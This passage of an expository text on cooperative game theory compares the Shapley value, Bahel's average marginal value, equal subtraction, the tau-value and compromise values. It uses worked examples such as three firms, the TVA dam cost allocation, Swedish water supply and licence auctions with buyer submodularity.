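When v(N) is 6.8, firm 2 adds 4 to firm 1 alone but only 3.8 to firms 1 and 3 together, so the game is not convex. The increase in firm 1's contribution, from 4 when it joins firm 2 alone to 4.8 when it joins firms 2 and 3, more than offsets this drop. When v(N) is 5, the Shapley value is roughly (2.17, 1.67, 1.17). Firms 1 and 2 together get about 3.83 but could make 4 on their own, although a stable division such as (2.5, 1.5, 1) exists.

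Average convexity therefore covers only a narrow band of extra cases in this game, and the Shapley value remains stable at values of v(N) well below that band. In a superadditive game with three participants who make nothing alone, the Shapley value is stable exactly when each participant's M_i is at least a quarter of the combined worth of the two pairs that include them. In the three-firm game, this condition fails first for firm 3, when v(N) falls below 5.25.

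### Paying the front of the line its full contribution

*Hyperadditive Games and Applications to Networks or Matching Problems* (Bahel, 2019) changes the averaging used in the Shapley value so that the resulting payments are stable in more games.

The participants still line up, but the first one, i, receives the full marginal contribution M_i. The others then play a smaller game in which any coalition S can still hire i at that price. The worth of S in this *marginal game* is

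the larger of v(S) and v(S with i) − M_i.

The second participant in line receives their full marginal contribution to this game, the others can then hire that person too, and the process continues down the line. The payments add up to v(N) because each one comes out of what is left. A game is *hyperadditive* if it and all the marginal games that arise in this way are superadditive. This means that however many people have already been paid, the rest never do better by splitting up.

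Bahel proves that in a hyperadditive game the payments are stable for every order. Their average over all orders, which he calls the *average marginal value*, is therefore also stable. Since anyone can be first in the order, everyone gets their full M_i in at least one stable division.

His example has one seller and two buyers, who would create 36 and 30 respectively by trading. The two averages are:

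| | Seller | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 23 | 8 | 5 |
| Average marginal value | 33 | 3 | 0 |

Under the Shapley value, the seller and the first buyer together get 31 but could make 36 on their own, and the seller and the second buyer together get 28 but could make 30, so either pair would leave. The average marginal value is stable. If the seller comes first, the seller takes all 36. If the first buyer comes first, that buyer takes 6, the seller gets 30, and the second buyer gets nothing.

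In a convex game, no coalition gains by hiring i at the price M_i, because i adds at most M_i to it. Each marginal game is then the previous game without i, and Bahel's payments are the ordinary payments by order of arrival, with the order reversed. The average marginal value therefore equals the Shapley value in convex games.

Hyperadditivity is a much weaker requirement than convexity. Suppose four people make 0 alone, 6 in pairs, 14 in threes and 20 together. The last person adds 6 after the third has added 8, so the game is not convex. The ordinary ordered payment (0, 6, 8, 6) is unstable because the first, second and fourth people receive 12 in total but could make 14 on their own. But the game is hyperadditive, and Bahel's method pays (6, 6, 6, 2), which no coalition can improve on. Bahel also shows that a game is hyperadditive if it has an indispensable participant and adding participants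 never reduces what a coalition makes. Games that divide the savings when several users build a network to connect to a common source are hyperadditive too.

The game where any two of three people can take a prize of 3 is not hyperadditive. Each M_i is zero, so the first person in line gets nothing and anyone can hire that person for free. Either of the other two could then take the prize with the first person's help, so they are worth 3 each separately but only 3 together. Bahel proves that the core and the bargaining set coincide in every hyperadditive game. They differ in Maschler's market with surplus left gloves, so that market is not hyperadditive either.

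### Pay that depends only on one's own contributions

Shapley originally derived his value from four axioms. Serrano lists them as budget balance, equal pay for participants who contribute equally to every coalition (*symmetry*), no pay for a participant who contributes nothing to any coalition, and *additivity*, which means that pay in the sum of two games is the sum of the pay in each. He considers additivity the least compelling because it mainly keeps the arithmetic simple.

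In 1985 Peyton Young replaced the last two axioms with a single condition, *marginality*. If a participant adds the same amount to each coalition in one game as in another, the rule must pay that participant the same in both. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies budget balance, symmetry and marginality.

These conditions are enough to compute the Shapley value of the glove game, by comparing it with a second game in which nobody makes anything alone, any pair makes 1 and all three people together make 2. In both games, participant 3 adds nothing alone, 1 to either of the others, and 1 to both of them together. The three people are interchangeable in the second game, so symmetry and budget balance give them 2/3 each. By marginality, participant 3 must also get 2/3 in the glove game. The two left-glove owners are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 1/3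 equally and get 1/6 each.

One can similarly reduce any game to simple cases by rewriting it as a list of bonuses. A coalition earns a bonus if it contains everyone in a particular group. In the three-firm game, the pairs have bonuses of 4, 3 and 2. These add up to 9, so the trio has a further bonus of 3. Removing a bonus whose group excludes firm 3 doesn't change what firm 3 adds to any coalition, so by marginality it doesn't change firm 3's pay. Repeating this step eventually leaves games in which symmetry and budget balance determine everyone's pay. Each group therefore splits its bonus equally, and firm 1 gets 4/2 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 4.5.

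Young's theorem implies that any rule other than the Shapley value must violate symmetry, budget balance or marginality. Paying everyone M_i satisfies symmetry, and it satisfies marginality because each M_i depends only on what i adds, so it must violate budget balance in some games. The average marginal value satisfies symmetry and budget balance but violates marginality, so a participant's pay can change because of something that affects only what the others can do.

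The same is true of any symmetric rule that always picks a stable division when one exists. In the game where each pair makes 1 and all three participants make 2, such a rule must pay 2/3 to participant 3. In the glove game, it must pay participant 3 the full 1. Participant 3 adds the same amount to each group in both games, but in the glove game the other two can't make anything together and have to compete.

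### Stability against incentives

When people's pay depends on what others can do, they can lose pay when their own group becomes more productive. A rule is *coalitionally monotonic* if raising the worth of one coalition, and changing nothing else, never lowers the pay of any of its members. The Shapley value has this property because the worth of a coalition enters each member's average with a plus sign. Young proved that with five or more participants, no rule that always picks from the core has it. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (Housman and Clark, 1998) extends this result to four participants and shows that infinitely many rules meet both conditions for three.

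Izquierdo and Rafels prove the result for four participants in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, using a family of small markets. In one of them, buyers 1 and 2 each want one item, and sellers 3 and 4 each have one. Buyer 1 creates a value of 3 with seller 3 and 2 with seller 4. Buyer 2 creates a value of 2 with seller 3 and 3 with seller 4. All four together create 6, and any three create 3.

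If the worth of {1, 2, 3} rises from 3 to 6, seller 4 becomes superfluous and must get zero. Buyer 2 could still make 3 with seller 4, so buyer 2 must get at least 3. Buyer 1 could make 2 with seller 4, so buyer 1 must get at least 2. That leaves at most 1 for seller 3. Seller 3 must therefore have received at most 1 before the increase, or the increase would leave seller 3 worse off. Repeating the argument with the other three trios shows that nobody received more than 1 in the original market. The four then received at most 4 in total, although they had 6 to share.

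Izquierdo and Rafels quote Michael Maschler as telling anyone who considers monotonicity essential that "you should sometimes discard the core". In convex games, monotonicity and the core do not conflict, because the Shapley value is monotonic and lies in the core.

The value also protects against some kinds of misreporting. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, consider a company dividing the credit for new customers among search, display and email advertising. Email alone scores −10 because people take it for spam. Email and search together score 40, email and display score 1, and all three score 54. Suppose the managers of search and email reassign 12 points of their joint effect to email. Email alone now scores 2, and email and display score 13, but email and search still score 40. Display adds 11 to email before and after the change,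 and its other contributions don't change either. Its Shapley value therefore stays the same, and the other two managers gain nothing in total.

Basteck and Huettner call this property *reallocation-proofness*. They show that the nucleolus, a rule that picks a stable division whenever one exists, lacks it. They see the Shapley value as a guard against coalitions that manipulate the game from inside, and core rules as a guard against coalitions that break away. The Shapley value does not prevent all manipulation from inside, however. If the managers could also keep the reported score of email with display at 1, display would appear to add 12 less to email. Its Shapley value would fall by a sixth of that, and search and email would gain 2 between them.

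The Shapley value also does not always give a participant enough reason to invest. Suppose firm 1 can spend 2 on an improvement that raises v(N) from 12 to 15 but only works when all three firms cooperate. Its marginal contribution M_1 would rise by 3, which is more than it spends. But its Shapley value would rise by only 1, so it would not invest if it were paid its Shapley value, even though the group would gain 1 after the expense.

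Defenders of the core can reply that good incentives inside a group are worth little if the group doesn't last. The difference between the core and the Shapley value matters most where leaving is easy. A right-glove owner who can sell to either of two people has no reason to accept the Shapley value of 2/3. Serrano therefore treats the core as a prediction for settings where any coalition can form freely, and the Shapley value as a standard of fairness.

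The Shapley value's defenders have a good case when participants cannot leave. An advertising channel cannot take its customers and start a rival company, so the company only needs a reasonable division of credit. The value also exists in every game, even when the core is empty. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which one party has 35, five parties have 13 each, and 51 votes pass a law. The core is empty because every division of the spoils leaves some majority able to do better, but the Shapley value still measures the parties' power. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth out of six, so it gets 1/3, and each small party gets 2/15.

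Under the right bargaining rules, the Shapley value can also predict what each participant will receive on average. Serrano describes a procedure devised by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. In its simplest version, a participant chosen at random proposes a division, which takes effect if everyone accepts. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the others start again. If firm 1's proposal failed, firms 2 and 3 would be left with a worth of 2 and could expect 1 each, so firm 1 can offer them 1 each and keep 10. For the same reason, firm 2 can keep 9 and firm 3 can keep 8. The proposer therefore collects their full marginal contribution. Firm 1 expects 10 when it proposes, 1.5 when firm 2 does and 2 when firm 3 does, for an average of 4.5, its Shapley value.

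In this procedure, however, two glove owners cannot agree on a sale and leave while the third is still bargaining. Motty Perry and Philip Reny studied a procedure that allows this. Anyone may make an offer to any coalition at any time, and if all its members accept, they leave with what they can make together. Serrano reports that the outcomes of Perry and Reny's procedure are exactly the core when the game and all the smaller games within it have stable divisions and the participants' strategies do not depend on past offers.

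## Scaling marginal contributions to fit the total

The three firms' marginal contributions of 10, 9 and 8 add up to 15 more than the money available. Averaging over orders of arrival removes the excess but requires the worth of every coalition, and 20 participants can form more than a million coalitions. Other rules reduce the M_i until they add up to v(N). The simplest of these needs only v(N) and the worth of each group that lacks one participant, which is 21 numbers for 20 participants.

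### Subtracting the same amount from everyone

*Equal subtraction* divides the excess equally among the n participants:

x_i = M_i − (the sum of all the marginal contributions − v(N)) / n.

The three firms give up 15/3 = 5 each, which leaves the stable division (5, 4, 3). If the M_i sum to less than v(N), the same formula shares out the surplus. In the game where any two of three people can seize a prize of 3, every M_i is zero and each person gets 1.

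Under this rule, nobody loses when the full group becomes more productive. If v(N) rises by a dollar and nothing else changes, every M_i rises by a dollar and the excess rises by n − 1 dollars, so everyone's pay rises by 1/n of a dollar.

Equal subtraction can leave participants with small contributions owing money. Suppose two firms can make 12 together but nothing alone, and a third firm adds nothing to any coalition. The marginal contributions are (12, 12, 0), the excess is 12, and equal subtraction pays (8, 8, −4). The third firm would have to pay 4 to take part, so it would leave.

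### The tau-value

The *tau-value*, which Stef Tijs introduced in 1981, guarantees everyone a floor before it shares out the rest. The floor is the participant's minimum right, defined earlier, which can be written as

m_i = the largest value, over coalitions S containing i, of v(S) − the sum of M_j over the other members of S.

Everyone then receives the same fraction t of the distance between their floor and their ceiling:

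τ_i = m_i + t (M_i − m_i), with t chosen so that the payments add up to v(N).

All three firms have a minimum right of zero, so t = 12/27 and the tau-value is (4.44, 4, 3.56), close to the Shapley value of (4.5, 4, 3.5). For the two firms with a useless partner, t = 1/2 and the payments are (6, 6, 0).

A participant's minimum right can be larger than what they make alone. In a four-person game from Quant and colleagues, the total is 10 and the marginal contributions are (2, 4, 6, 3). Participant 3 makes nothing alone, but the first three participants can make 7 together. Participant 3 could pay participants 1 and 2 their marginal contributions of 2 and 4 and keep the remaining 1. The minimum rights in this game are (1, 0, 1, 0), and the tau-value is about (1.62, 2.46, 4.08, 1.85), which is stable. Equal subtraction pays participant 1 only 0.75, which is less than the 1 that participant 1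 can make alone.

In the three-firm game, both rules leave every coalition better off than it would be on its own:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firms 1 and 2 | Firms 1 and 3 | Firms 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal subtraction | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Tau-value | 4.44 | 4 | 3.56 | 8.44 | 8 | 7.56 |

Subtracting the same amount from each M_i preserves the differences between them, so firm 1 still gets 2 more than firm 3. When all the floors are zero, the tau-value preserves the ratios instead, which reduces firm 1's lead over firm 3 to 0.89.

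Both methods of scaling weaken the best argument for paying M_i, that a participant who raises the total by a dollar earns a dollar more. In the earlier example, firm 1 could spend 2 on an improvement that raises v(N) from 12 to 15. Its pay would rise by 1 under equal subtraction and by 0.97 under the tau-value, so it would not invest.

The tau-value requires the minimum rights to sum to at most v(N) and the marginal contributions M_i to sum to at least v(N). Both conditions hold whenever the core is non-empty, because every division in the core gives each participant at least their minimum right and at most M_i. *Extensions and Modifications of the τ-Value for Cooperative Games* (Driessen and Tijs, 1984) extends the definition to all games.

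### Dams on the Tennessee River

Engineers were scaling marginal contributions before game theorists named them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency, built dams that controlled floods, made the river navigable and generated electricity. The TVA Act of 1933 made the agency responsible for deciding how much of the cost to assign to each purpose. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a review of the system's costs and benefits, there were seven allocation reports, the first on the Wilson, Norris and Wheeler dams.

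Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, describe the methods that the TVA's engineers and economists considered. The *separable cost* of a purpose is how much the total cost would fall if the project dropped that purpose. Separable costs usually add up to less than the total, because the project needs a dam wall whichever purpose it drops. The remainder is the *nonseparable cost*. The *equal charge* method bills each purpose for its separable cost and an equal share of the nonseparable cost. The *alternative cost avoided* method divides the nonseparable cost in proportion to what each purpose saves by paying its separable cost instead of building its own facility.

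Water engineers later adopted a variant, the *separable costs-remaining benefits* method (SCRB). If a purpose's benefits are smaller than the cost of a separate facility, SCRB uses the benefits instead, since nobody would pay more for a facility than it is worth.

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, work through SCRB for three towns. Separate water supplies would cost A, B and C 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars, and a joint supply would cost 10.6 million. The nonseparable cost is 2.4 million:

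| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Separable cost | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| Remaining benefit | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Share of nonseparable cost | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| Charge | 6.02 | 3.56 | 1.02 | 10.6 |

The towns save 1.6 million by cooperating. In the game of dividing these savings, a town's marginal contribution M_i is its stand-alone cost minus its separable cost, which is its remaining benefit. The M_i sum to 4.0 million, and the 2.4 million excess over the savings equals the nonseparable cost. Both of the engineers' methods reduce the M_i to fit the savings. SCRB scales them proportionally, so each town keeps 40% of its M_i, and the equal charge method subtracts 0.8 million from each.

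For the 16 multipurpose projects operating in June 1945, the TVA's accounts gave these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a separate system | 225.5 | 227.7 | 374.9 | 828.2 |
| Direct cost in the joint system | 41.3 | 47.3 | 128.6 | 217.1 |
| Difference | 184.3 | 180.4 | 246.3 | 611.0 |

The joint system cost 562.8 million, which left 345.6 million of joint costs to divide. Navigation pays 104.2 million of this, flood control 102.1 million and power 139.3 million, in proportion to the differences. The figures use direct costs, which accountants can trace to one purpose. Driessen (1988), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Cost Allocation Problem*, notes that direct costs may be in the nature of marginal costs, but the two need not be equal.

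*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper on the first three dams, argued that the division of joint costs matters less than it seems, because each purpose also has its own separate costs. In the 1945 figures, splitting the joint costs equally would reduce power's share of those costs from 40% to 33%, but its share of total costs only from 48% to 43%.

Heaney and Straffin (1981), in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, connected the problem of the dams with the core, the nucleolus and the "propensity to disrupt". The last of these, which Dermot Gately proposed in 1974, is the amount the others would lose if a participant left, divided by the amount the participant would lose:

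(M_i − x_i) / (x_i − v(i)).

At (5, 4, 3), the three firms' propensities are 1, 1.25 and 1.67, so firm 3 has the most damaging threat relative to its own loss. Paying firm 3 more lowers its propensity but raises that of whichever firm pays for it. The highest propensity is therefore as low as possible when all three equal 1.25, at (4.44, 4, 3.56). In the game of dividing savings, equal propensities mean payments proportional to the M_i, as under the alternative cost avoided method.

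The TVA's allocation problem also led to an early statement of the core. According to Young and colleagues, J. S. Ransmeier required in his 1942 study of the agency that no participant or group of participants pay more than it would cost them to act alone.

### Groups that pay too much

Scaled rules do not always meet Ransmeier's condition for groups. Suppose two designers can make 10 together on one project, and three engineers can make 10 together on another. Each project needs its whole team, and neither team needs the other. The total falls by 10 if any one person leaves, so all five marginal contributions are 10 and sum to 50, while the total is 20. Equal subtraction and the tau-value both pay everyone 4. The designers then receive 8 together, but they would do better on their own, where they can make 10.

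Losing both designers also lowers the total by just 10, as does losing all three engineers, but the rules credit each person with a separate 10. The Shapley value pays each designer 5 and each engineer 3.33, and these payments are stable.

This game is convex, and five is the smallest number of participants for which such an example exists. Tijs and Driessen report that the tau-value is always stable in convex games with up to four participants, but not with five or more. Among all games with a non-empty core, the guarantee stops at three, where the floors and ceilings fully determine the core. (The tau-value is also stable in markets with one indispensable participant, whatever their size.)

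Young and colleagues found the same problem in data from southern Sweden, where they grouped 18 municipalities into six units that could share a water supply for 83.82 million kronor. The units around Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could together supply themselves for 27.26 million, but SCRB would charge them 29.80 million. With the same cost estimates, the equal charge method would charge them 28.29 million and the tau-value about 29.65 million, so those scaled rules fail too. Stable charges do exist, such as the nucleolus, which charges the three units 25.67 million.

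The shortfall comes from the other three units. Their separable costs sum to 44.31 million, but serving all three adds 56.56 million to the cost of serving Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund. SCRB charges the three units only 54.02 million, so Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund subsidize them.

Under SCRB, a cost overrun can also lower a participant's charge. Suppose the joint project costs 4 million more while the alternatives' costs stay the same. Every separable cost rises by 4 million, so the nonseparable cost falls by 20 million. The Kävlinge unit, which had the largest share of the nonseparable cost, then pays 5.46 million instead of 5.62 million. Equal charges would rise by 0.67 million for each participant.

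In the Swedish case, charging by population would bill the Malmö unit 34.22 million for water it could supply itself for 20.81 million. SCRB at least charges no single unit more than it would pay alone. This makes it hard to accept, for this case, Young and colleagues' conclusion that dividing costs by a single criterion such as population may be preferable to SCRB if the participants find the criterion fair.

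### When equal subtraction lands at the centre of the core

In *1-convex* games, every way of sharing the excess is stable. The *gap* of a coalition is the sum of its members' marginal contributions minus its worth, so the gap of the grand coalition is the excess. A game is 1-convex if the excess is not negative and no coalition has a gap smaller than the excess. Theo Driessen introduced these games in his 1985 dissertation, and Dehez extends his results in *1-Convex Transferable Utility Games*.

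The condition means that after everyone outside a coalition S has received their full marginal contribution, enough money is left to pay S its worth. If outsiders receive less, more is left for S. So any division that adds up to v(N) and pays nobody more than their marginal contribution M_i is stable.

The three-firm game with a total of 12 is not 1-convex. The excess is 15, but firm 1 alone has a gap of only 10, and loading the whole excess onto firm 1 would leave it with −5. The picture changes if the total falls to 5 while the pairs still make 4, 3 and 2. The marginal contributions are then (3, 2, 1) and the excess is 1. The gaps of the single firms are 3, 2 and 1, and each pair has a gap of 1, so the game is 1-convex. The core is a triangle with these corners:

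- (2, 2, 1), where firm 1 bears the whole excess
- (3, 1, 1), where firm 2 does
- (3, 2, 0), where firm 3 does

With n participants, the core is a *simplex*, the equivalent of a triangle in n − 1 dimensions. At each corner, a different participant bears the whole excess. (If the excess is zero, the core is the single point where everyone gets M_i.) Averaging the corners gives equal subtraction, in which each participant bears 1/n of the excess. Here the resulting payments are (2.67, 1.67, 0.67). The Shapley value, by contrast, was unstable at this total.

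The tau-value also lies at the centre. A participant's minimum right is M_i minus the smallest gap of any coalition they belong to. In a 1-convex game the smallest gap is the excess, so every participant's minimum right is the same distance below their M_i, and everyone gives up the same amount.

Bankruptcies can take this form. Dehez considers an estate of 1,000 and creditors who claim 150, 200, 350 and 400. The claims exceed the estate by 100, and even the smallest creditor would receive 50 if the others were paid in full. Each creditor gives up 25, so the payments are 125, 175, 325 and 375.

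Dehez also applies the rule to firms that share patents. Three firms can earn 10, 20 and 30 from a product, and they own patents that would cost the others 3, 7 and 9 to invent around. A firm's marginal contribution is its profit plus the value of its patents, so the marginal contributions exceed the total profit by 19, the value of all the patents. Under equal subtraction, each firm pays a third of 19 into a pool and collects the full value of its own patents. The firms end up with about 6.67, 20.67 and 32.67.

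### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

*Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (Gilles and van den Brink, 2025) generalizes the tau-value by allowing other floors and ceilings for each participant's payment. A *compromise value* pays each participant their floor plus a fraction of the gap between their floor and ceiling. The fraction is the same for everyone and is chosen so that the payments add up to the total available.

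No participant's ceiling can be below their floor. Once everyone has been paid their floor, the floors in the remaining game must be zero, and each participant's ceiling must have fallen by exactly the amount that participant received. Using v(i) as the floor and v(N) as everyone's ceiling generally violates the last condition, because paying the floors lowers every ceiling by the total paid to all participants.

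For any suitable pair of bounds, Gilles and van den Brink prove that the compromise value is the only budget-balanced rule with two properties:

- *Minimal rights*: paying the floors and then applying the rule to the remaining game gives the same result as applying the rule directly.
- *Restricted proportionality*: if all the floors are zero, payments are proportional to the ceilings.

Some rules set each participant's ceiling at whatever would remain if all the others received only their floors. For these rules, requiring equal pay when the floors are zero can replace restricted proportionality.

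Equal subtraction belongs to this family. When the M_i sum to more than v(N), its ceiling is M_i and its floor is M_i minus 1/(n − 1) of the excess. It has the same ceiling as the tau-value and differs only in the floor. For the three firms, the floors are (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), and the floors of any two firms add up to what that pair can make. Paying the floors uses 4.5 of the 12 and leaves 2.5 more for each firm.

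Here are some of the rules that Gilles and van den Brink cover, applied to the three firms with totals of 12 and 5:

| Rule | Floor | Ceiling | Total of 12 | Total of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal subtraction | M_i − excess/(n − 1) | M_i | (5, 4, 3) | (2.67, 1.67, 0.67) |
| Tau-value | minimum right | M_i | (4.44, 4, 3.56) | (2.67, 1.67, 0.67) |
| Gately value | v(i) | M_i | (4.44, 4, 3.56) | (2.5, 1.67, 0.83) |
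| KM-value | least that i adds to any coalition | most that i adds to any coalition | (4.44, 4, 3.56) | (1.82, 1.82, 1.36) |
| Equal split of the gains | v(i) | v(N) minus what the others make alone | (4, 4, 4) | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) |

The KM-value is new as a named rule. It exists in every game because, whatever order people arrive in, the amounts they add lie between its bounds and sum to v(N). But when the total is 5, firms 1 and 2 get only 3.64 between them under the KM-value and 3.33 under an equal split, although they could make 4 together. Both rules satisfy the axioms for their own bounds. Because the axioms take the floor and ceiling as given, they can't be used to settle a dispute between someone who wants (5, 4, 3) and someone who wants (4.44, 4, 3.56). The two would have to argue about whether firm 1 is entitled to a floor of 2.5, even though some stable divisions pay it nothing.

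## Markets with one indispensable participant

Equal subtraction and the tau-value cut everyone's payment below their marginal contribution M_i because the full contributions add up to more than v(N). If a group can make nothing without one particular participant, such as the owner of the goods for sale, a simpler way to balance the budget is to pay everyone else their full M_i and let that participant keep the rest. This *remainder division* adds up to v(N) by construction, so it remains only to check whether some coalition would leave.

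Suppose a seller has two identical licences, which are worthless to the seller, and three buyers want one each. They value a licence at 10, 8 and 5. The best sale gives the licences to the first two buyers and creates 18. Removing buyers has these effects:

| Buyers removed | Worth of the rest | Loss | Sum of their M_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 18 | 0 | 0 |
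| First and second | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| First and third | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Second and third | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| All three | 0 | 18 | 8 |

The buyers receive 5, 3 and 0, and the seller keeps 10. Each winner pays 5, the value of a licence to the buyer who went without. The seller's marginal contribution is 18, because there is no sale without the licences. Paying all four participants their full marginal contributions would take 26, so the buyers can get theirs only if the seller accepts less than 18.

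### When the others are substitutes

The test for stability assumes that a coalition without the seller makes nothing and that adding a buyer never reduces what a coalition makes.

A coalition without the seller has no reason to leave, because its worth is zero and no M_i is negative. Now take a coalition that includes the seller, and let T be the group of buyers outside it. The members of T receive the sum of their M_i, so the coalition receives v(N) minus that sum. By leaving, it could make v(N without T). It therefore stays if and only if

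v(N) − v(N without T) ≥ the sum of M_i over the members of T.

Every coalition with the seller leaves out some group T of buyers, so the remainder division is stable exactly when this inequality holds for every such group. The buyers are then *substitutes*, meaning that losing a group of them reduces the total value by at least the sum of the separate losses. In the licence sale, the inequality holds in every row of the table. Losing the first two buyers reduces the total value by 13, although their marginal contributions sum to only 8, because the third buyer can replace either of them but not both.

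In *The package assignment model*, Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002) found this condition by asking when prices can support the remainder division. They allow each package of goods to have a different price for each buyer. In *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming*, Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues (2002) restate the result that the buyers are substitutes if and only if some set of such prices supports the efficient sale and leaves each buyer with exactly M_i.

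These prices can differ between buyers even when the items are identical. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, two buyers compete for two identical items. The first would pay 12 for one and 13 for both, and the second would pay 12 for one and 20 for both. Each gets one item, for a total value of 24. Their marginal contributions are 4 and 11, so the first pays 8 and the second pays 1. If both buyers also face a price of 9 for the pair, neither wants to switch, and the seller earns 9 whether each buyer takes one item or one buyer takes both. No single price per item could give each buyer one item and a gain equal to their marginal contribution. Below 8, the second buyer would want both items, and at 8 or more, that buyer would gain at most 4 instead of 11.

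Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the condition to a workplace where workers do better by forming a union than by bargaining separately. In the earlier example of a firm that makes 6 with one worker and 10 with two, each worker's marginal contribution is 4, but the firm loses 10 if both leave. The remainder division gives each worker 4 and the firm 2. Whenever the inequality is strict for some group, as it is here, its members could hold out for more if they could commit to acting together, like the glove owners' cartel.

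If the others are not substitutes, the owner's remainder may be negative. Suppose an owner and two assistants earn 10 together, but nothing unless all three are present. Each assistant's M_i is 10, so the two are owed 20 and the owner would have to add 10 of their own money. In a sale of goods, the seller's remainder cannot fall below zero, but when the goods complement one another, the remainder may be too small to keep the seller from dealing with other buyers.

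### Diminishing contributions with and without an owner

In the earlier game, one person makes 3, two make 5 and three make 6. Diminishing contributions made the core empty, because nobody could take the 3 that remained after everyone received their M_i of 1.

Now suppose the three people are workers who can make nothing without the owner of a workshop. The owner makes 3 with one worker, 5 with two and 6 with all three. Each worker's marginal contribution is still 1, and paying each of them that amount still leaves 3. This time the owner can take the remaining 3, because the owner's ceiling is 6. The result is stable because the owner and one worker receive 4 but could make only 3, and the owner and two workers receive 5, which is all they could make.

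The workers can no longer go off on their own, where they did best. The group has also gained an owner, whose contribution rises with the number of workers, from 3 with one to 5 with two and 6 with three. Because the workers' contributions diminish, their M_i add up to less than the total, and the owner can take the rest.

### Stability whoever turns up

The substitutes condition only covers participants leaving the full group, so a scheme that satisfies it may fail if even one participant is absent from the start.

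In another workshop, some jobs take two people. The owner makes 1 with one worker, 3 with two and 4 with three. Each worker's M_i is 1, while losing two workers costs 3 and losing all three costs 4. The workers are therefore substitutes, and the owner keeps 1 after paying them. But if one worker falls ill, each of the remaining two has a marginal contribution of 3 − 1 = 2, so their pay would total 4, although the workshop makes only 3.

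*Cooperative Games Arising From Information Sharing Situations* (Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer, 2000) gives a graphical test for cases like this, where only the number of workers matters. The test uses a graph of the worth against the number of participants. The workers are substitutes if no part of the graph rises above the straight line through its last two points. For the scheme to hold after any absence, the graph must also never get steeper. The second workshop's graph rises by 1, then 2, then 1, so it meets the first condition but not the second.

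The stronger condition is *buyer submodularity*, which means that a buyer adds at most as much to a larger group containing the seller as to a smaller one. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom, who first published their result in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (2002), proved that the following three statements are equivalent:

- The game is buyer-submodular.
- Whichever buyers take part, the remainder division for that group is stable.
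- Whichever buyers take part, the stable divisions are exactly those that pay each buyer between zero and their marginal contribution to that group and give the seller the rest.

Every stable division pays each buyer at least zero and at most their marginal contribution, so to get from the first statement to the third we only need to show that every division within these limits is stable. Let S be the group taking part, and suppose a smaller group R, which includes the seller, is considering leaving. If the missing buyers join R one at a time until S is complete, the amounts they add sum to v(S) − v(R). Each buyer joins a group contained in S without that buyer, so by submodularity each adds at least their marginal contribution to S. Since no buyer is paid more than that contribution, the buyers outside R receive at most v(S) − v(R) in total. This leaves at least v(R) for R, so R has no reason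 to leave.

The third statement implies the second because the remainder division puts every buyer at their upper limit.

To get from the second statement back to the first, suppose that the game is not buyer-submodular. Then a buyer's contribution rises at some single step, so there must be a group S with two buyers i and j such that

v(S) − v(S without i) > v(S without j) − v(S without i and j).

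In the remainder division for S, everyone other than buyers i and j together receives v(S) minus those two buyers' marginal contributions, or v(S without i) + v(S without j) − v(S). By the inequality, this is less than v(S without i and j), which the others could get on their own, so they would leave. In the workshop with two workers, the only other participant is the owner, who would get −1 in the division and 0 alone.

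In the slides *Substitute Goods and Multi-Item Auctions*, Milgrom (2011) notes that a game is buyer-submodular if and only if the arrival of another buyer never raises an existing buyer's marginal contribution. If only the first two buyers attend the licence sale, they do not compete, so they keep 10 and 8 and the seller gets nothing. Adding the third buyer cuts their payoffs to 5 and 3 and raises the seller's to 10. A fourth buyer who values a licence at 7 would cut their payoffs further, to 3 and 1, and raise the seller's to 14.

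Brânzei and colleagues extend this to the other stable divisions. Each buyer has their own fixed fraction and receives that share of their marginal contribution to whichever group forms. As the group grows, each buyer's pay falls or stays the same, and the seller's rises or stays the same. Every stable division for the full group belongs to a scheme of this kind.

Many ordinary sales are buyer-submodular. In *One-seller assignment markets with multi-unit demands*, Robles and Núñez (2014) prove that this holds for a seller with any collection of objects if each buyer wants up to a fixed number of them and values a package at the sum of the values of its objects. They replace a buyer who wants three objects, for example, with three copies who want one each, and then apply Shapley's result for buyers who want a single object.

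More generally, Ausubel and Milgrom show that it is enough for the goods to be substitutes for every buyer, meaning that a higher price for one good never lowers a buyer's demand for another. A new buyer takes some goods from the others, which affects them like a rise in the prices of those goods, so they value the remaining goods more. The next buyer therefore takes goods that the others value more, and so adds less.

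### A core shaped like a box

In the licence sale, a stable division can pay the first buyer anything from 0 to 5 and the second anything from 0 to 3, whatever the other receives. The third buyer always gets 0. The core is a rectangle when plotted with the first two buyers' pay on the axes. With more buyers who each contribute something, the core is a box with one dimension per buyer. The seller's best division is the corner where all buyers get 0, and the remainder division is the opposite corner.

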